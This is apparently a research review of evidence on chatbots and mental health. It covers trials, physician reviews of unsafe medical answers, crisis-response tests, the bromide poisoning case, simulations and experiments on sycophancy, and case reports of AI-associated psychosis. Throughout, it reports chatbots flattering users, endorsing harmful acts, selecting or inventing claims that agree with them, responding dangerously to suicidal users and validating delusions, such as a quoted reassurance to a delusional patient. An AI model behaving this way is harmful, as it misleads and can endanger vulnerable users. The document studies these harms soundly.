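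Everyone in this trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off talking to a friend or to nobody. It also tested a safer product than the public used, because a second AI model checked every reply and replaced any it flagged as harmful. Without that filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. The participants were members of the general public who each had a single conversation, so the results are weak evidence about people in crisis or people who confide in a chatbot every night.

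In a newer trial of repeated use, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a summary of the user's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third's had neither. People's sense of closeness to the chatbot and their views of its usefulness changed more with repeated use than with personalisation. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the evidence on personalisation is stronger than the evidence on repeated use. The researchers had noticed in a pilot that the chatbot made conversations more emotional, and they instructed it not to before the main trial.

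Users' own ratings are a weak substitute for these comparisons. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 91.7% of young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it at least somewhat helpful. The survey's investigators cautioned that the chatbots' flattering tone might explain some of that approval. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, people said the advice they followed had made them feel better, but they rated hobby advice just as highly.

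### Expert reviews of chatbot answers

Expert reviews are faster than trials and can find dangerous answers that a trial would be too small to detect. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues put 222 questions to four public chatbots in late 2024. Fifteen physicians (sixteen, according to the paper's introduction) assessed the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They judged an answer problematic if it fell below what a qualified specialist would write, and unsafe if acting on it could hurt someone.

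| Chatbot | Problematic | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | not significantly different from the others |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (a few answers from 3.0) | 43.2% | 13.1% |

The questions covered general medicine, women's health and children's health, so the percentages aren't error rates for mental health advice, though a few questions overlap with it. All four chatbots gave problematic answers to "How do you calm a racing heart?", which someone might ask during a panic attack or a heart attack. When asked what to do about a suicidal child, Llama sensibly advised asking the child directly, but it didn't mention going to an emergency department if the child was actively suicidal. Across the review, the chatbots' most common fault was not asking for information that the answer depended on.

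Draelos and colleagues note that 43 million Americans ask chatbots medical questions each month, and estimate that even if only 5% of answers were unsafe, there would be over two million unsafe answers. This estimate is probably too high, because they deliberately chose the type of question most likely to produce unsafe advice. Only one physician marked each answer, and no doctors answered the same questions for comparison.

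The choice of questions can greatly change the result. Another review rated 49.6% of 250 answers given by five chatbots in February 2025 as problematic, according to Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice*. The researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misleading advice on subjects where misinformation is common, such as vaccines and stem cells. The result helps identify weaknesses, but it doesn't show that half of ordinary health answers are problematic.

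Chatbots do better when experts compare their advice with advice that people use. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked chatbots' advice on wellbeing above top-voted Reddit replies overall, as well as for warmth and likely effectiveness. They also ranked GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on nearly every measure. None of these reviews followed anyone who used the advice.

### Tests of responses to people in crisis

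In a crisis, one bad reply could matter more than many good ones. Draelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which chatbots encouraged delusional thinking and often responded dangerously to suicidal users. When a user in one test mentioned losing a job and then asked a factual question that hinted at suicidal intent, GPT-4o replied that it was sorry and answered the question.

Researchers have since extended these tests to newer models. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) uses one message and one reply per case. That format makes it easy to compare many chatbots, but it can't show what happens when someone reveals their distress gradually. In the Oxford trial, half the first messages that the researchers read closely were incomplete, and a person who is ashamed or frightened may hold back even more.

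The format of a test can also create failures, as *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues about tests of consumer health chatbots. For example, a chatbot that has to pick one letter from a list can't ask a question first, although asking one might be the safest thing to do in a real conversation.

A good test also needs cases that aren't emergencies. Otherwise, a chatbot could pass by sending everyone to hospital. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* has a suitable design. Two people sorted 227 real patient questions by urgency, and the researchers then graded how strongly four chatbots urged each patient to seek help.

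Even a correct referral can have drawbacks. Kahlon and colleagues describe interviews with 19 people who used chatbots for mental health support. Some of them felt rejected when the chatbot switched to standard safety messages at their lowest moments, and one began to censor what they told it. So few interviews can't show how common these reactions are, but a test that scores only the chatbot's reply would miss them.

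### Reassurance that keeps anxiety going

Even accurate advice could harm some people. Clinical psychologist Javad Abbasi Jondani argues that chatbots may worsen obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and severe anxiety by offering endless reassurance, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Unsupervised AI chatbot use may unintentionally reinforce psychiatric symptoms*.

In an invented example, a man with OCD drives over a bump and fears that he has hit someone. He asks a chatbot, which tells him, correctly, that it was almost certainly a pothole. He feels better for ten minutes, then asks whether he would have heard a scream. Each answer brings relief, which makes him more likely to ask again the next time he is afraid. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which a habit grows stronger because it removes something unpleasant. He also never learns that the fear would have faded without an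 answer.

Friends and relatives eventually get tired of the same question or refuse to answer it, but a chatbot will answer it as many times as someone asks. Better calibration might not help, because someone who is told that the chatbot is 99% sure may keep asking about the remaining 1%.

The mechanism is plausible, but Abbasi Jondani's article is a theoretical argument, informed by trying out chatbots from the point of view of people with various difficulties. He plans to test the mechanism. Researchers could randomly assign people with OCD either to a chatbot that keeps answering or to one that gently points out the repetition, then measure how much time they spend on compulsions some weeks later. Most people who ask for reassurance don't have OCD, and for them one accurate answer may be enough.

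Abbasi Jondani also worries that easy comfort from chatbots leads people to put off seeing a professional. In the survey of young Americans that Kahlon and colleagues describe, those who used chatbots for mental health advice had 1.89 times the odds of having discussed their mental health with a doctor in the previous six months, after statistical adjustment. This gives some reason to doubt his argument but doesn't refute it, because people with worse symptoms may seek more help of every kind. Still, chatbots haven't replaced doctors for all of these users.

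### Trials of chatbots built for therapy

The best evidence of benefit comes from chatbots designed to treat mental health problems. Many deliver cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change habits that keep them unwell. In an early trial, depression fell more among students who used a chatbot called Woebot for two weeks than among students who received only information. The review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* puts the difference at about 0.44 standard deviations, which would leave the average Woebot user less depressed than about two thirds of the comparison group. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

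Therabot is a generative AI chatbot from Dartmouth College in the United States. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. Among participants with depression who used Therabot, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51%, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

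Therabot did not cause all of that 51% improvement. People tend to join trials when they feel especially bad, and many would have improved somewhat anyway. Comparing Therabot users with people on a waiting list accounts for this. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that Therabot users improved more than the waiting-list group in depression, anxiety and disordered eating. But people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so part of the difference could come from Therabot users' expectations or from having something to do each day.

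*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* used a tougher comparison, testing an AI therapy tool against digital workbooks containing CBT exercises. People used the AI tool more than the workbooks, but it did not improve their depression or anxiety significantly more. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten trials of CBT chatbots and found a small benefit for depression and no significant benefit for anxiety. Participants in such trials almost certainly know they are talking to a chatbot, so their hopes for it may affect the symptoms they report.

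These results support careful use of the chatbots tested. They don't show that ChatGPT or a companion app would have the same effects, because general chatbots follow no treatment plan and people use them without a clinician overseeing. Heinz and colleagues, quoted in Psychiatric News, similarly say that companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms".

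Telling a general chatbot to behave more like a therapist may not be enough to make its users better off. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, some participants talked to a version of GPT-4o whose instructions drew on CBT and other therapies. Their wellbeing was no better than that of participants who talked to a version with minimal safety instructions. Each participant had only one conversation and most weren't ill, so the trial is weak evidence about treatment.

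The most useful trial would randomly assign patients to a therapy chatbot, a general chatbot or neither. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* used this design, with ChatGPT as the general chatbot, but many participants dropped out and the trial was too small to detect modest differences.

### A case of bromide poisoning

Trials with a few thousand people can easily miss rare, serious harms. If wrong advice seriously injured one user in 10,000, a trial the size of Luettgau and colleagues' would probably include no cases. Doctors' reports on individual patients can show that such harms occur.

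*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was seeing and hearing things that weren't there, and after he tried to leave, the doctors held him involuntarily. He later explained that he had wanted to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he had replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide he had bought online after consulting ChatGPT.

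His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital with fluids and an antipsychotic drug. Two weeks after he went home, he was still well without the drug.

The report is strong evidence that bromide caused his psychosis. The blood test confirmed the poisoning, his symptoms eased as treatment cleared the bromide, and doctors have known for more than a century that bromide can cause paranoia and hallucinations. He also had several vitamin deficiencies, which may have contributed.

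The evidence about ChatGPT's part is much weaker, because the doctors never saw the conversation. The man remembered reading that bromide could replace chloride, which is true for some purposes, such as cleaning. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that the chatbot suggested the swap to him, but the doctors couldn't establish that. He might have asked about food and received dangerous advice, or asked a chemistry question and applied the answer to his diet.

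He had also planned the experiment himself, after reading about the harms of salt and drawing on what he had learned about nutrition in college. Without ChatGPT, he might have given up the idea or found bromide some other way. Even a complete conversation log would show only what ChatGPT told him, not what he would have done without it.

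## Testing whether an agreeable chatbot makes people more certain of false beliefs

People often talk to a chatbot about something they half believe, and a reply that agrees with them can make them more certain of it. Some researchers have worked out how steady agreement would affect a perfectly logical user, and others have randomly assigned real people to chatbots that agree with them or challenge them.

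### A logical user and a flattering chatbot

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. The user starts out giving a 50% chance to each answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulations, they are safe.

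In each round, the user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, such as two of the day's headlines, and tells her about one of them. She then updates her belief. The evidence is weak. If vaccines are safe, each headline has a 3/5 chance of suggesting safety and a 2/5 chance of suggesting danger. If they are dangerous, the chances are reversed.

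With probability π, the chatbot flatters the user by making whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent the claim. Otherwise, it picks one of the two headlines at random and reports it truthfully. The trusting user assumes that the chatbot always picks at random and reports truthfully.

Her belief is easiest to follow as odds, meaning the probability that vaccines are dangerous divided by the probability that they are safe. She starts with odds of 1. A headline suggesting danger is (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5 times as likely if vaccines really are dangerous, so it multiplies her odds by 1.5. A headline suggesting safety divides them by 1.5. After hearing n more claims of danger than of safety, she has:

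odds = 1.5ⁿ, and certainty = 1.5ⁿ ÷ (1 + 1.5ⁿ)

One net confirmation takes a user to 60% certainty of the falsehood, three to 77% and six to 92%. The twelfth takes her from just under 99% to 99.2%, and Chandra and colleagues count any user who reaches 99% as a catastrophic delusional spiral. Her only mistake is to treat the chatbot's replies as a fair sample of the evidence, and she reasons soundly from them at every step.

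### How often the simulated users became certain

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of flattery. When the chatbot never flattered, very few simulated users became certain of the falsehood. The chance that claims pointing the wrong way ever outnumber those pointing the right way by 12 is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%, according to the formula for a random walk.

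The share of users who became certain of a false belief was significantly higher at every level of flattery tested, even 10%, and it reached 50% when the chatbot always flattered. The replies of a chatbot that always flatters contain no information about vaccines, so users drift towards whichever opinion they happened to voice early on. Half end up certain of the falsehood and half certain of the truth.

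Extending the random-walk calculation gives a rate of about 31% for a chatbot that flatters half the time and 44% for one that flatters 80% of the time. Both figures are for conversations of unlimited length, so the rates over 100 rounds would be slightly lower.

The rates climb because the user's opinion affects the evidence the chatbot gives her next. Suppose the chatbot flatters half the time. While she is undecided, 45% of its replies suggest danger, so the conversation tends to correct her. At 60% certainty, which she can reach after a single misleading headline, the replies are evenly split. Above 60%, most replies strengthen her false belief, and about 70% do once she is 99% certain.

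False claims alone have a weaker effect. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that sometimes made random claims, regardless of what the user had said. It made some trusting users certain too, but significantly fewer than the flattering chatbot did at every level above zero.

### Why accurate facts and warnings leave some risk

One possible remedy is to stop the chatbot from inventing things. Chandra and colleagues simulated a flattering chatbot that could report only true headlines but could choose which of two to mention. Only 40% of headlines suggest that vaccines are dangerous, but when a user says she thinks they are, the chatbot has at least one true headline that supports her 64% of the time (1 − (3/5)²). The remedy helps because in the other 36% of cases both headlines suggest safety, and the chatbot has to report one of them. By the random-walk calculation, a chatbot that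 always flatters but can't invent claims would make about 15% of trusting users certain of the falsehood, compared with 50% for one that can.

The other remedy is to warn users. In this version, the user knows how a flattering chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it flatters, so she estimates the rate from the conversation while also judging whether vaccines are dangerous. To see how a warning helps, suppose she knew that the chatbot flattered exactly half the time. A reply agreeing that vaccines are dangerous would have a probability of 0.8 if they were dangerous and 0.7 if they were safe, so it would multiply her odds by only 1.14. She would need 35 such replies in a row to become more than 99% certain that vaccines are dangerous. A reply that contradicted her would still shift her odds as much as one from a chatbot that never flattered.

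Warned users became certain of the falsehood much less often, but still significantly more often than with an honest chatbot when flattery made up between 10% and 50% of replies. The rate fell once flattery reached 60%, because a chatbot that agrees with nearly everything is easy to recognise. Warned users were more vulnerable to a chatbot that flattered them with selected facts than to one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because selected facts look more like honest reporting.

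Neither remedy removes the effect, because the user can't be sure whether the chatbot keeps agreeing to flatter her or because she is right, and in the model she has no other source to check. The remaining risk for warned users is small, though. A user whose assumptions about the chatbot are correct should be wrong about one time in 100 when she is 99% sure, so no more than about 1% of warned users can become that certain of the falsehood, averaged over all the levels of flattery they consider possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter when there are so many users, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

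### What the model leaves out

The results depend heavily on how often real chatbots flatter. Chandra and colleagues use a figure of 50 to 70%, from tests by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, report that those tests used medical and mathematical questions, and that the models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%. The difference matters because, if the simulated chatbot flatters less than about 17% of the time, each reply is more likely to favour the truth than the falsehood, however convinced the user has become. The tests did not use conversations with people who were developing a delusion.

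The simulated user also hears only from the chatbot. In real life, a friend who contradicted her with equally good evidence would undo one confirmation, and a trusted doctor might undo several. The model therefore describes an isolated person better than a typical user. It treats every reply as new evidence, whereas a real person who heard the same argument 12 times might give it little extra weight after the first.

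The model explains growing certainty better than psychosis. A Bayesian user would abandon the false belief after seeing enough honest evidence against it, but people with clinical delusions typically keep them despite such evidence. However, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) reports that chat logs from affected users fit a pattern in which user and chatbot amplify each other's delusional claims.

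### An experiment with a number puzzle

Batista and Griffiths reach a similar conclusion from a different assumption, that the chatbot gives examples that would be typical if the user's guess were correct. They prove that such a chatbot leaves the average belief of a large group unchanged while making each person surer of a particular guess. In an invented example, 100 drivers each think there is a 70% chance that a noise comes from the brakes and a 30% chance that it comes from the exhaust. After long conversations with the chatbot, about 70 would be nearly certain that it was the brakes and about 30 that it was the exhaust, though as a group they would know no more about the noise than before.

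Batista and Griffiths tested this on people using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. They showed 557 participants the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated how likely they were to be right, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. A person who guessed "goes up by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which rules it out.

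| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Instructed to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Instructed to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions about choosing examples, did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. Nearly all of them failed to find the rule, yet on average they became slightly more confident. Users of a fifth version, which praised them but had no instructions about sequences, did no worse, and 11.8% of them found the rule. The choice of examples therefore seems to have mattered more than the praise.

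The comparison with random sequences is the most striking, but it is somewhat uneven because 16% of people in that group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The difference in success between the confirming and contradicting versions could be due to chance. The ordinary chatbot's responses might also reflect helpfulness rather than agreeableness, since a person who states a guess may seem to be asking for examples that fit it. People also have little personal stake in a number puzzle that takes about five minutes.

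### Conflicts with other people

Beliefs about one's own behaviour have more to do with wellbeing. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They endorsed potentially harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, 47% of the time.

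The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the Reddit posts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how the ratings of people who received agreement differed from those of people who received criticism, with 95% intervals.

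| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or mechanical tone | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

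Neither the tone nor the label made a significant difference to these two ratings. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. The live conversations were the most realistic test and had the smallest effects. Even there, the experiment measured what people said they would do, not whether they later made up with the other person.

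It is hard to say how many of these people became more certain of something false. Reddit readers had already judged the behaviour in the imagined disputes to be wrong, but the researchers heard only one side of the real disputes, so some participants who grew surer of themselves may have been right.

There was also no group without a chatbot and none with a neutral one, so the one-point difference in the live experiment could mean that agreement made people more certain, that criticism made them less certain, or both. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

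### Political opinions and self-regard

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants in total, including a comparison group who talked to the chatbot about owning cats and dogs. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, people discussed gun control with GPT-4o. Some used a chatbot instructed to validate their views, some used one instructed to question them, and some used one with neither instruction. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

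Brief conversations with the validating chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while the questioning ones had the opposite effects. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, summarise the same research more cautiously. They report that chatbots without special instructions had no effect on political attitudes, and that those instructed to agree or disagree only sometimes shifted them. The findings are therefore better evidence of what a chatbot can do when told to flatter than of what chatbots ordinarily do.

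The third experiment separated the effect of facts from the effect of validation. Some chatbots gave facts supporting one side, and others agreed or disagreed without giving any facts. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain people's opinions were, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the simulations, in which a chatbot could mislead users by choosing which true facts to present. It also suggests that removing every compliment from a chatbot's replies might not make users' opinions any better founded.

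Talking to a validating chatbot also made people more likely to see themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This effect deserves attention because grandiose beliefs are a feature of mania and some delusions. But many people rate themselves above average without any encouragement, and a shift on a questionnaire after a short chat is far from being a symptom.

Participants saw the chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and the ones that disagreed as highly biased. A warning about sycophancy might therefore fail because people, unlike the warned user in the simulations, don't recognise sycophancy when it favours their own side.

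A smaller study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), found less of an effect. It had 200 people discuss three policy questions, including a ban on single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version prioritized accuracy over agreement, two flattered users to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. People changed their opinions at rates that did not differ significantly between versions. Those who used the accuracy-first version had higher odds of becoming less confident than those who used the version with no special instructions, but the average change in confidence did not differ significantly between groups. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

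### Comparing an agreeable chatbot with no chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann compared talking to a chatbot with having no conversation in an experiment with 1,510 American adults. Each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or what a taxpayer owed. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes before deciding.

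The standard chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who decided alone. On questions with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

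Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a version instructed to help participants feel confident in their leanings. It reduced the convergence, so flattery had some effect on users. But it did not leave them significantly further apart than people who had no conversation. This version was much more sycophantic than the 102 other models they checked, while the standard one was about average.

One likely explanation is that a biased adviser can still be informative. If 62% of the considerations support a person's leaning, the other 38% don't, and some of those may be new to them. Regular users may also discount praise they have come to expect. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that flattery distorts decisions only when it exceeds what people are used to or when they don't notice it. People who used AI at least weekly did show more convergence than those who used it less.

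Most of these decisions involved small sums, and participants had formed their leanings moments earlier. A man who has spent three months convinced that his colleagues are plotting against him is far more committed to his belief. He may also steer the conversation towards evidence that supports it.

The experiments conflict less than they appear to, because they compared different things. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with criticism, and Rathje and colleagues got their clearest results from chatbots instructed to take a side. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that even the word "sycophancy" varies in meaning. Some researchers use it for agreeing with a false claim, and others for excessive praise or for withholding a correction.

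Together, the results are good evidence that people end up surer of themselves when a chatbot agrees with them than when it criticizes them. They are much weaker evidence that an ordinary chatbot leaves people surer of false beliefs than they would have been without one. The number puzzle experiment comes closest, since users of the ordinary chatbot became more confident in wrong answers, but it had no comparison group that worked without a chatbot.

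### Minutes of conversation and months of use

These conversations were all short, with eight rounds in Cheng and colleagues' study and three in the number puzzle. In the simulations, a trusting user needs at least 12 rounds, and usually dozens, to reach 99% certainty. The reported cases of delusion developed over weeks or months. Small effects could build up over that time if each conversation starts from a slightly firmer belief, or they could fade between conversations as the user talks to other people.

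The participants were mostly volunteers from online panels, and the researchers did not recruit people with psychosis. Someone who is becoming psychotic may see personal meaning in coincidences and give a chatbot's agreement far more weight than a healthy volunteer would. An agreeable chatbot could therefore have almost no average effect on volunteers but a large effect on that person.

Researchers couldn't ethically assign people at risk of psychosis to a flattering chatbot for a month, but they could lengthen the number puzzle to 50 rounds, or spread it over several weeks, and include a group that works alone. The puzzle's rule doesn't affect participants' health, and researchers could tell them the answer at the end. The study would show whether confidence in a wrong answer keeps growing, but not whether confidence in a frightening belief does too.

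### Evidence that chatbots can correct false beliefs

Chatbots can also make people less certain of false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The standard chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment made people more accurate even though it was sycophantic. In the number puzzle, people who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those whose chatbot chose the examples in its usual way.

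These successes probably all came from showing people evidence they would not have looked for themselves. A chatbot that argues someone out of a conspiracy theory could presumably argue someone else into one. The outcome depends on which claims it selects and whether they are true.

Users may not welcome being corrected. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred and chose chatbots that agreed with them over ones that challenged them. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, although it kept to correct answers under pressure better than the ordinary version did (82% accuracy against 60%).

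People don't want unlimited flattery, however. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the flattering versions and the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering version less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. A company could probably avoid making its chatbot more sycophantic without losing users, but it might lose some if the chatbot regularly challenged them. Participants in an experiment have a reason to stay through an uncomfortable conversation, while someone at home who doesn't like being contradicted can close the window or ask a different chatbot.

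## Judging a reported case of delusion after long chatbot use

Most of the direct evidence on whether long chatbot use can make someone psychotic comes from reports on individual patients and their chat logs. These reports typically describe someone who talked to a chatbot for days or weeks and came to believe something impossible. That sequence doesn't establish that the chatbot caused the belief, because the person may also have been sleepless, taking drugs or already falling ill.

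### What AI-associated psychosis means

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can involve delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thinking. The term "AI-associated psychosis" describes psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen alongside heavy chatbot use, but it is not a diagnosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that published accounts describe delusions far more often than hallucinations or disordered thinking.

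Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, uses the word "associated" because nobody yet knows how the psychosis and the chatbot use are connected. He describes three possibilities to López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Heavy use could be a symptom. For example, one of his patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, but the showers don't cause the mania. Chatbot use could also bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or make a vulnerable person ill sooner or more severely.

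The term "AI psychosis" is easily applied too broadly. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, criticise one published definition that covers any psychiatric symptom that begins or worsens after intense use of AI. That definition would include a woman whose anxiety and insomnia got worse, even if she knew her worries were excessive. An investigator should therefore first establish whether the person was psychotic. Neither holding a false belief nor falling in love with a chatbot is enough. The American diagnostic manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change when the evidence conflicts with them, so a man who drops his theory of faster-than-light travel once a physicist points out the mistake does not meet the definition. Nielsen and Osler consider even this definition rough, because it doesn't cleanly separate delusions from superstition or conspiracy theories.

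### Four checks and what they can rule out

Doctors who suspect that a medicine has harmed a patient ask when the symptoms began, what else could explain them, and what happened when the patient stopped taking it. They can ask the same questions about a chatbot, which also leaves a written record.

**When did the symptoms and the heavy use begin?** If the symptoms came first, heavy chatbot use can't have started the illness, though it may have made it worse. If heavy use came first, it remains a possible cause, along with everything else that happened around that time. Psychosis often begins with weeks or months of poor sleep, withdrawal and vague suspicion, which patients may not recognise as illness. Relatives and old messages can help date these changes, and the chats are timestamped.

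**What else could explain the symptoms?** The investigator asks about earlier mental illness, family history, sleep, recreational drugs and prescribed medicines, and orders medical tests. In the bromide case, a blood test revealed a physical cause that the chat log could not have confirmed. Ruling out other causes makes it more likely that the chatbot contributed, but it may have contributed even if another cause is found, because causes can combine. Sleep loss is especially hard to interpret. A man may stop sleeping because he is becoming manic, or he may stay up all night because the chatbot keeps replying. If the chatbot kept him awake, the sleep loss is part of how it harmed him, not a separate explanation.

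A full transcript can show who first raised the delusional idea, whether the chatbot challenged it, and whether the user had asked for fiction or role-play. If the user's first message already describes the whole delusion, that conversation didn't create it. If the chatbot consistently disputed the belief, flattery is a poor explanation. Screenshots rule out little, because whoever chose them may have left out the warnings or the worst replies. Even a complete conversation may omit saved memories, custom instructions and other chats. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) recommends also asking patients how attached they are to the chatbot, whether they use it overnight, and whether they have told it beliefs they have hidden from other people.

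If a delusion persists for months after the person stops using the chatbot, continued conversation can't be sustaining it, although earlier conversations may have started it. If the delusion fades, the chatbot may have contributed. But patients often stop using chatbots when they enter hospital, where they also start medication, sleep more and stop taking recreational drugs, and any of these changes could explain the improvement. A relapse after the person resumes using the chatbot would be stronger evidence if nothing else had changed, but doctors could not ethically arrange that test.

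### Three published cases

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional, treated by psychiatrists at UCSF, who believed that she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. She had never been psychotic or manic before, but she had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, took a prescribed stimulant, and described a longstanding tendency towards magical thinking. She first used GPT-4o after losing a lot of sleep while on call, and became delusional during another sleepless night of chatting with it. Given this timing, the chatbot is a possible cause, but so are the sleep loss and the stimulant.

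Her chat log is the best evidence that ChatGPT contributed. She raised the idea herself, asking whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself, and urged the chatbot to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and, as she became more convinced, reassured her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital. Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot helped her delusions to form, whereas a television may only be something a delusion is about. She had worked with language models and understood the technology, so technical knowledge does not guarantee protection.

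Her recovery and relapse are harder to interpret. Her delusions cleared within a week in hospital, where doctors gave her an antipsychotic and medication for sleep, and stopped the stimulant. The delusions returned three months later. She had gone back to ChatGPT, but her outpatient psychiatrist had also stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had slept badly while travelling. She found the newer GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate", and the second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that this supports the idea that her chatbot use was coincidental. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause. The evidence fits that view, and she might well have become psychotic without ChatGPT, though perhaps with a different delusion.

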